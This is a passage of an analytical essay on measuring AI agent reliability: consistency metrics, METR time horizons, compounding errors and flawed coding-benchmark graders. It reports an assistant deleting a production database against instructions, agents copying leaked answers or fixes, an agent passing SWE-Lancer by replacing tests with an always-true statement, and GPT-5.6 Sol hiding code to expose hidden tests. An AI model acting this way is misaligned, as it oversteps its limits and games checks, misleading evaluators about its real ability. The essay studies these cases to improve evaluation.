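Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses. OpenClaw came first by a hundredth of a point, effectively a tie, so this conflict of interest hardly affects the findings here.

### The Princeton study

Pass^k measures only whether the agent succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed a broader account of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to certify that systems are dependable. They divided reliability into four dimensions and defined twelve metrics.

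The four consistency metrics measure whether repeated runs have the same outcome, involve similar kinds of action, follow a similar order, and use similar amounts of time and money. The three robustness metrics each divide the agent's accuracy under one type of disturbance by its normal accuracy. The disturbances are faults such as a tool that times out, harmless changes to the environment such as reordered data fields, and instructions reworded without changing their meaning.

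Predictability is whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. Three metrics compare the agent's stated confidence in each answer with the results. Calibration is good if, for example, the agent is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is good if the agent tends to be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines both by averaging the squared difference between confidence and outcome.

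The two safety metrics measure how often the agent breaks a constraint and how much harm it does. A pass@1 score treats all failures alike, even though deleting a production database is much worse than formatting a report badly. The software company Replit's coding assistant deleted one in July 2025, despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 14 models on tau-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files or several steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only modestly. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, extends this to 15 agents and 24 months, with much the same result. The newest models it covers include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are both older than GPT-6 Astra. Both were more accurate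 than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

The tracker also corrects a mistake in how the preprint measured outcome consistency. The researchers meant to score each task from 0, when the runs split evenly between success and failure, to 1, when every run has the same outcome. They divided the variance of the outcomes by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. But they used the sample variance, which estimates the variance of a wider population and is larger than the variance of the runs themselves whenever results are mixed. For a task solved in 3 of 5 runs, this gives 1 − 0.30/0.24 = −0.25, which they rounded up to 0. Every task with mixed results received a 0, even one solved in 4 of 5 runs.

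After four readers independently pointed this out, the researchers replaced the formula with

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task solved in 3 of 5 runs now scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04, and one solved in 4 of 5 scores 0.36. A task solved in all five scores 1, but so does a task that the agent fails all five times.

The researchers wanted the metrics to be independent of accuracy so that they could compare weak and strong agents. As a result, the least accurate agent on the tracker, which solves only 16.7% of its tasks, scores higher for outcome consistency (0.80) than another agent that solves 71.1% (0.71). The weaker agent's results vary less, but few people would call it more reliable.

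The team also found that agents could sometimes find GAIA's answers. The folder available to the agent included a file with the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers. The final version closes all three routes. Besides inflating accuracy, such leaks can make an agent look inconsistent, since it may find the answer in one run and miss it in the next.

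### Whether reliability really lags behind accuracy

Whether reliability lags depends on how we measure it. The tracker's overall score matches a plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and excludes safety. Because an average can hide very different trends in its components, the table below compares the tracker's published scores, from 0 to 100, for the five least accurate and five most accurate of the 15 agents. The last column shows how much of the distance to a perfect score the more accurate group has closed.

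| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Share of shortfall closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32.6 | 76.8 | 66% |
| Consistency | 73.4 | 78.6 | 20% |
| Predictability | 56.6 | 81.4 | 57% |
| Robustness | 89.8 | 95.2 | 53% |
| Safety | 90.2 | 98.4 | 84% |

Stronger agents improve on weaker ones by far fewer points in consistency, predictability, robustness and safety than in accuracy. But the weaker agents already scored about 90 for robustness and safety, so the stronger ones could gain only about 10 points on each. As a share of the gap to a perfect score, safety improves more than accuracy, predictability and robustness improve almost as much, and only consistency clearly lags. This comparison orders agents by accuracy instead of release date, so it does not directly test Princeton University's claim about progress over time.

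Predictability also partly measures accuracy, because the tracker's predictability scores equal its Brier scores, which depend on both how often an agent is right and how well its confidence matches whether it is right. An agent that always claimed to be certain would have a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Discrimination, which better reflects whether a user can tell which answers to check, rises only from 59.6 to 66.8 between the two groups.

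In Koc and colleagues' results, the improvement in reliability depends on the metric, even within a single set of runs. Between the average configuration and GPT-6 Astra, pass@1 rises about 18 points, from 44.4% to 62.5%. Pass^3 rises about 21 points, from 28.2% to 48.8%, so by this measure reliability improves at least as much as accuracy. But if we apply Princeton's corrected formula to the same results, outcome consistency rises only from 0.71 to 0.77.

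Both measures are correct, but they measure different things. Pass^3 rises when an agent goes from always failing a task to always succeeding at it, which is real progress for someone who wants to hand over more work. Outcome consistency doesn't change in that case, because the agent was just as consistent when it failed. It rises only when fewer tasks have mixed results, and here the improvement is small. A better agent can therefore do more tasks dependably while the number of tasks with uncertain outcomes stays nearly the same.

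### Simple questions with small variations

Results are also inconsistent on short tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on elementary questions without tools. The exam has 544 prompts, in families of four closely related questions. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

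The top five models answered 96% to 98% of individual prompts correctly, and each succeeded at least once in every prompt family. But on average, they were right every time in only 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%, which still left a gap of 7.6 points between the share of families in which it succeeded at least once and the share in which it never failed. Among all 18 models, the largest gap was 80.1 points.

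These gaps are about what we would expect if mistakes were scattered across the exam. A model with an independent 98% chance of getting each prompt right would get all four right 92.2% of the time, and one with a 96% chance would do so 84.9% of the time. If the mistakes had clustered in a few families that a model could not do, the all-correct scores would have been closer to 98% or 96%. Mistakes cluster much more on ShellBench, where Astra failed every attempt at about a quarter of the tasks. The leading models seem to have few families of easy questions that they can't do, which also makes their occasional mistakes harder to predict.

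The exam can't give an error rate for ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose its starting prompts partly for "Shock Value", meaning that people would be surprised to see a leading model fail them. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models have made significant progress on the exam in the last six months, and Google is now collecting more everyday questions that they still get wrong. Future versions may therefore stay difficult by design, for the same reason that new agent benchmarks do.

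The four questions in a family differ slightly, so the all-correct score also mixes two kinds of failure. A model may give different answers to the same question, or it may handle one version well and another badly. The second kind could mean that the model has learned a solution that fits only some versions of a problem. Experiments that disguise familiar coding tasks test for this narrow pattern matching more directly. In this exam, though, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so many of the mistakes probably came from misreading the picture.

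### Why memorisation does not readily explain the variation

If a model solves a task and then fails the same task an hour later, the difference must come from the run, because its training data and anything it memorised have not changed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Small differences in how computers round numbers can also change the result. In a long task, an early choice, such as which file to open first, affects what the agent reads next and therefore what it does afterwards.

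In the tracker's results, agents tended to use similar kinds of action from one run to the next, but the order varied more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. If so, greater ability could itself make agents vary more between runs.

Firm memorisation should make an agent more consistent, because a model that had memorised a bug fix would tend to reproduce it on every attempt. Memorisation could help explain why an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others. It is a much less natural explanation for tasks the agent solves only sometimes, because the model has memorised the same material on every attempt and still gets different results.

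One weakness of this argument is that memory can be partial. A model might faintly remember a fix and produce it in six attempts out of ten, or know a project well enough to look in the right folder most of the time. Memorisation would then raise the agent's chance of success from, say, 20% to 60%, and make its results more variable. But the agent would still need some other source of randomness to pass one run and fail the next, and an agent with a 60% chance of success without any memorisation would vary just as much.

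ShellBench also shows that agents' results vary between runs of the same task when they have little opportunity to recall answers. Its developers wrote new tasks with invented people, bookings and emails, and Koc and colleagues ran the models before the planned public release of 20 of those tasks. The models may still have been familiar with the format, because Parsewave, the company behind the method used to construct the tasks, has also used it to make training tasks for leading AI developers. That familiarity could improve an agent's performance on such tasks, but it would not supply specific answers, such as the name of the right restaurant.

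Researchers could also test the role of memorisation here by running the agent many times on each task in matched sets of seen and unseen tasks. If reliable recall were raising its scores, the agent should solve more of the seen tasks every time, and pass^k should fall more slowly on that set as k increases. If pass^k started at the same level and fell at the same rate on both sets, memorisation would be a poor explanation for both the agent's score and its inconsistency.

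## Why errors add up over long tasks

The arithmetic behind pass^k also applies within a single run when the agent must get every step right. If it has a probability p of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to about 90%.

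We can also ask how long a task can be before the agent's chance of success drops to some level s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 7-step task without an error. At 99% accuracy per step, it has the same chance on a 69-step task, and at 99.9%, on a 693-step task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a short test but allows tasks ten times as long. By the same reasoning, an agent can have a nearly perfect score on short tasks and still fail most long ones.

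The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The last assumption is the least realistic, because agents can often notice and repair their mistakes. In the SymPy example, an agent that made a bad edit would see its script crash again and could try a different edit. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage. Only 0.1% of its steps then ruin the task, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

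In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. But agents still struggled without clear feedback, which could explain some of the gap between coding benchmarks and other work. An agent can see at once that it has a bug when its script crashes, but it may get no sign of a mistake when it relies on an out-of-date email.

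### Time horizons and half-lives

Steps in real work are hard to count, because one agent may do in ten actions what another does in fifty. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent attempts each task in METR's suite several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate at different task lengths. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons describe how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

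Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success then halves with every additional stretch of a certain length, much as a radioactive material decays. That stretch is the agent's half-life, and it equals the 50% horizon, T₅₀. The chance of completing a task of length t is

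S(t) = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

To find the 80% horizon, we set S(t) to 0.8 and take logarithms:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on one-hour tasks should therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

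The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close to 0.32, given how noisy the measurements were. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

A constant failure rate fits later models much less well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. A constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. For METR's newer suite, the table adds figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes from METR's data file.

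| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Newer | 4.9 h | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | Newer | 5.9 h | 66 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Newer | 12.0 h | 70 min | 0.10 |

Opus 4.5's ratio nearly doubled between the two suites. METR had expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and it later corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The ratio of 0.09 was therefore partly due to how METR measured it. Still, every ratio in the table is below 0.32, so a constant failure rate can't fully explain them.

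### Why the 80% horizon is so short

METR's curve has two parameters, the 50% horizon h and a slope β:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Solving for an 80% success rate gives a horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). The ratio of this horizon to h therefore depends only on the slope, β, and a flatter curve makes the ratio smaller.

Leading models occasionally fail very short tasks. METR's curve treats such failures as almost impossible, so a few of them can make the fit much flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

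Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, making success appear to fall more gradually as tasks get longer. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, it timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. A rough correction for this noise gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. This raises the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still only about half of what a constant failure rate would give.

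Another cause is variation between tasks, which Ord had raised in a footnote. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls to 80% at about 40 minutes, mostly because it fails the harder tasks. It doesn't fall to 50% until about 3 hours, because the agent still completes most of the easier ones. The ratio of the first time to the second is 0.22, although the failure rate is constant within each kind of task.

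METR's results show a lot of this variation, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ShellBench. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

How long a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If errors accumulated by the minute, the 30-minute tasks would offer fifteen times as many chances to fail and should be much harder.

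### Whether agents get worse as they go

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis of a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change over the course of a task:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, rises if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. Hamilton's estimates of k for agents clustered around 0.6, which implies a ratio between the horizons of 0.322^(1/0.6), or 0.15, much closer to the measured ratios. A k below 1 also suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, which is the opposite of what we would expect if early mistakes kept causing new ones.

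But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a time-horizon curve can't establish this. If some tasks are harder than others, the same curve can result from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. In the example with two half-lives, the rate seems to fall only because most of the long tasks the agent completes are the easier kind.

Repeated runs can help test whether an agent's failure rate rises as it works. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a similar two-hour task. If the rate rises, success on the two-hour task is less likely. Zhao therefore compared how often two runs of the same task both succeeded with how often single runs succeeded on longer tasks.

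No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. Results on METR's original suite suggested a rising rate for all five leading models. The evidence from the newer suite was weaker. Only five leading models had enough runs for Zhao's strictest comparison, and three of them showed a rising rate. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten leading models showed a rising rate.

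These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. The rate could also rise just because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

### An experiment on execution alone

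Sinha and colleagues had already done this with an artificial task. They gave a model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers chose the words, so the model did not need to plan, and the prompt contained all the information it needed. It could not have memorised the answers, because the numbers were random.

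Almost every model was nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy fell as the turns went on. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that error rate. Because pⁿ assumes that accuracy p stays constant over n turns, it overestimated how often the models would finish without a mistake.

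To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but smaller models still did worse than at the start, so the length of the text alone lowered their accuracy. All the models, including the largest, made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers rose.

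Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting earlier answers helped models that did not reason first, but asking them to check their work did not completely solve the problem.

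Reasoning also let models handle many more words in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which does not use reasoning, could not handle more than six, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, handled more than 100. When 80% accuracy was required, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

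Leading agents now use reasoning models, so they may be much less prone to self-conditioning than the models that answered directly. But an agent doing real work can't ignore its history the way Qwen3 did, because it has to build on its earlier decisions. If it puts a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, the figure stays there however carefully it reasons about the next step. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning also caused many failures in more realistic agent tests, including GAIA.

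*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measures how success declines as tasks get longer, although it does not test self-conditioning. It covers 10,664 runs on several kinds of task at varying lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of error per step fitted the decline better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the other eight, success dropped sharply at some length, and strong models were nearly perfect until then. The kind of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model did. The simple formula therefore seems a fair approximation in many cases when only the length changes.

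### How much of the gap length can explain

The longest horizon METR has listed for its Time Horizon 1.1 suite is roughly 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Shorter horizons are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy".

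In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

We can roughly estimate how much task length matters. Suppose that an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks. If its failure rate is constant over time, it would complete 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of eight-hour tasks. METR's curve falls more slowly, with the task length for 80% success one sixth of the length for 50% success. On that curve, the agent would complete 44% of eight-hour tasks. Length alone could therefore lower its score by 36 to 63 percentage points, even if memorisation had no effect. That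 drop is large enough to account for much of the difference between scores on SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks take a person less than an hour, and scores on tests of longer work.

A drop of the predicted size doesn't prove that task length caused it. The median project on the Remote Labor Index takes 11.5 hours, for which the same two curves give success rates of 8% and 38%. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, within that range. But success on that benchmark did not fall as projects got longer, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

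Task length also can't explain why agents do worse on some tasks than on others that take a person just as long. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because models have trouble seeing what is on the screen.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests something similar about real work. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under Ord's original model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, which would make the second figure about 21%, so success fell less with length than the model implies. But 46% is low for tasks of two to four hours, given that Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite.

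In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can do. The comparison is rough because the tasks, models and methods of estimating human time all differ. Still, accumulating errors could explain a gap between tasks of the same length only if agents make more errors per hour in real work or repair fewer of them, and that difference would itself need explaining.

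METR's results also make it unlikely that success falls with task length because models have memorised the answers to short tasks. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, and removing the public ones changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon changes more, falling from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the ones responsible for most of the difference. METR suspects that the model is just especially good at that type of task.

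Accumulating errors could, however, magnify the effect of memorisation. If familiarity with a project raised an agent's accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error would rise from 37% to 61%. That half-point advantage could easily go undetected in a test of single steps.

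## What a passing grade measures

Every success rate and time horizon given so far depends on a grader's decision about which attempts succeeded. Some graders accept bad work, others reject good work, and an agent can sometimes pass without doing the task. The harness also affects how well an agent performs. All of these can distort a score even if the model has memorised nothing.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

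Hidden tests check what a program does when it runs. Software maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions and comes with its own documentation and tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small experiment on how much this matters. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each.

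The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had formatting errors, three had missing or poor documentation, and one got the main feature wrong. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes, on average, to finish each of these four patches, about a third of the time the original developers took per task.

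Four patches are a tiny sample, and METR's researchers did not maintain either project. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so a less demanding team might have accepted some of the patches.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger study with real maintainers as reviewers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, and asked them to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study.

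Maintainers can be inconsistent too. METR therefore mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged in the past, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this baseline, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The 68% baseline may be too high, because a maintainer might have recognised a fix that the project had already merged. If so, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

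METR also calculated time horizons from the two sets of verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the automated grader's verdicts and 8 minutes based on the maintainers'. For GPT-5, whose code the maintainers found to be of much lower quality, the horizon was 39 minutes with the automated grader and 2 with the maintainers. SWE-bench Verified covers too narrow a range of task lengths to give precise horizons, so METR relies only on the general finding that horizons based on the automated grader are much too long.

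These results do not show that agents cannot write code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. Some rejections were for poor style, which a better prompt might prevent. But the maintainers also rejected patches because they did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, and the tests should have caught those failures.

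The study also gives some indirect evidence about memorisation. The maintainers would presumably have accepted a recited copy of the human fix about 68% of the time. They accepted the models' passing patches much less often, so a substantial share of those patches were probably not copies. Recitation would have narrowed the gap between the grader and the maintainers.

### Tests that reject good work

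METR also checked whether the automated grader had rejected valid patches. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the grader, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. METR did not choose these patches at random, but the result suggests that SWE-bench Verified seldom rejected good work from these models, which OpenAI's screening was meant to ensure.

The errors seem to be much more common in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks from a different set of projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February 2026, after an audit of SWE-bench Verified found flawed and contaminated tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July.

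That estimate combines two reviews. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task inside its repository and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both could have missed some broken tasks.

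OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Some tests require implementation details that aren't in the instructions. Some instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce, and others point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. All three can make a good solution fail. The fourth type, a test that barely checks the requested feature, lets an incomplete solution pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

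Subtracting those shares leaves 23% to 25% of the tasks with faults that can cause good work to fail. If no agent could pass any of those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75% to 77%. Yet OpenAI reports that leading models reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some tasks that OpenAI considers unfair. The score alone doesn't show whether they picked a solution that happened to match the test, worked out the project's conventions from nearby code, or remembered the original fix.

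*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples of both kinds of error from an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so an agent could skip the new feature and still pass. Another task involves an operator in a program called flipt that should check that a value is *not* in a list. The original developers wrote it incorrectly, and the benchmark copied their incorrect tests. For the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, the operator should return "true", but the test expects "false", so an agent that follows the instructions will fail. The post relies partly on Claude's analysis of the tasks, though a reader can check the flipt example by hand.

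### Datacurve's audit

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve evaluated agents' attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks, whereas OpenAI had evaluated the tasks themselves. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Based on its verdicts, the official grader had accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

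VentureBeat also reports that about a third of all verdicts were wrong, so both percentages must be shares of all attempts. Datacurve's judge therefore passed 15.5 percentage points more of the attempts than the official grader did (24 minus 8.5). If the judge was right, SWE-bench Pro considerably understated the average agent's success rate.

One agent failed because it had organised its code differently from the original developer. The developer had moved some logic into a separate internal function, while the agent had written the same logic directly where the program needed it. Both approaches work, but the tests loaded the developer's function by name, so they failed on the agent's code.

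Datacurve has a commercial interest in these findings, because it published them alongside its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported grader error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1%. Its audit also covered few tasks and relied on a language model's judgement, which the Remote Labor Index results showed can be badly wrong. OpenAI's audit also found more faults that reject good work than faults that let bad work through, which gives some independent support. But OpenAI isn't neutral either, because its models compete on the same leaderboard.

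In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) submitted the reference solutions from Datacurve's benchmark to the benchmark's own graders. Four of the 113 failed, and they failed again when Kim reran them separately. The cause could be a faulty task, an unstable test or a change in the software since Datacurve built the benchmark. In Kim's first run, all 113 had failed because Kim's computer was missing a software component. An agent tested on that setup would have scored zero, however good its code was.

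### Passing without doing the task

An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing anything. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give an example from tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. Its airline section includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. The correct final database for these requests is the original one, so an agent that does nothing passes.

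Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks. An agent that always returned an empty reply would therefore score 38%, more than the 35% an agent based on GPT-4o achieved. The empty-reply agent would also seem perfectly reliable, because it would pass the same tasks on every attempt, keeping its pass^k at 38% for any k.

Zhu and colleagues use this case to explain two conditions that a benchmark has to meet. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The airline tasks violate this condition because an agent can pass them without knowing anything about ticket rules. The second is outcome validity, which means that the grader passes an agent only when it has succeeded. A test that accepts a faulty patch violates this condition.

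The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. Some errors lowered scores rather than raising them. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section broke after the sites changed. This lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

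Other benchmarks let the agent tamper with the grader or find the answers. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% by replacing the test files with a statement that is always true, such as "1 equals 1". In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes found the human-written fix on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs.

Datacurve found that some agents also copied fixes without using the internet, because SWE-bench Pro supplied each repository with its full stored history, including the later fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied it in more than 12% of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. Copied fixes accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial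 Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because of this copying.

Programmers normally read a project's history, but in real work that history doesn't contain the solution to an unfixed bug. Copying and memorisation both lead the agent to submit something very close to the original fix, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to read the record of the agent's actions and see whether it opened the answer.

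### One model, three time horizons

When researchers catch an agent cheating, they have to decide how to count the attempt. This decision had a large effect when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

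| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, although the model and its attempts are the same in every row. This is partly because METR's suite contains so few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were designed for 16 hours or more. If Sol cheated on a few of the longest tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends almost entirely on how those attempts are counted. Leaving them out doesn't solve this, because several of the long tasks then have no results.

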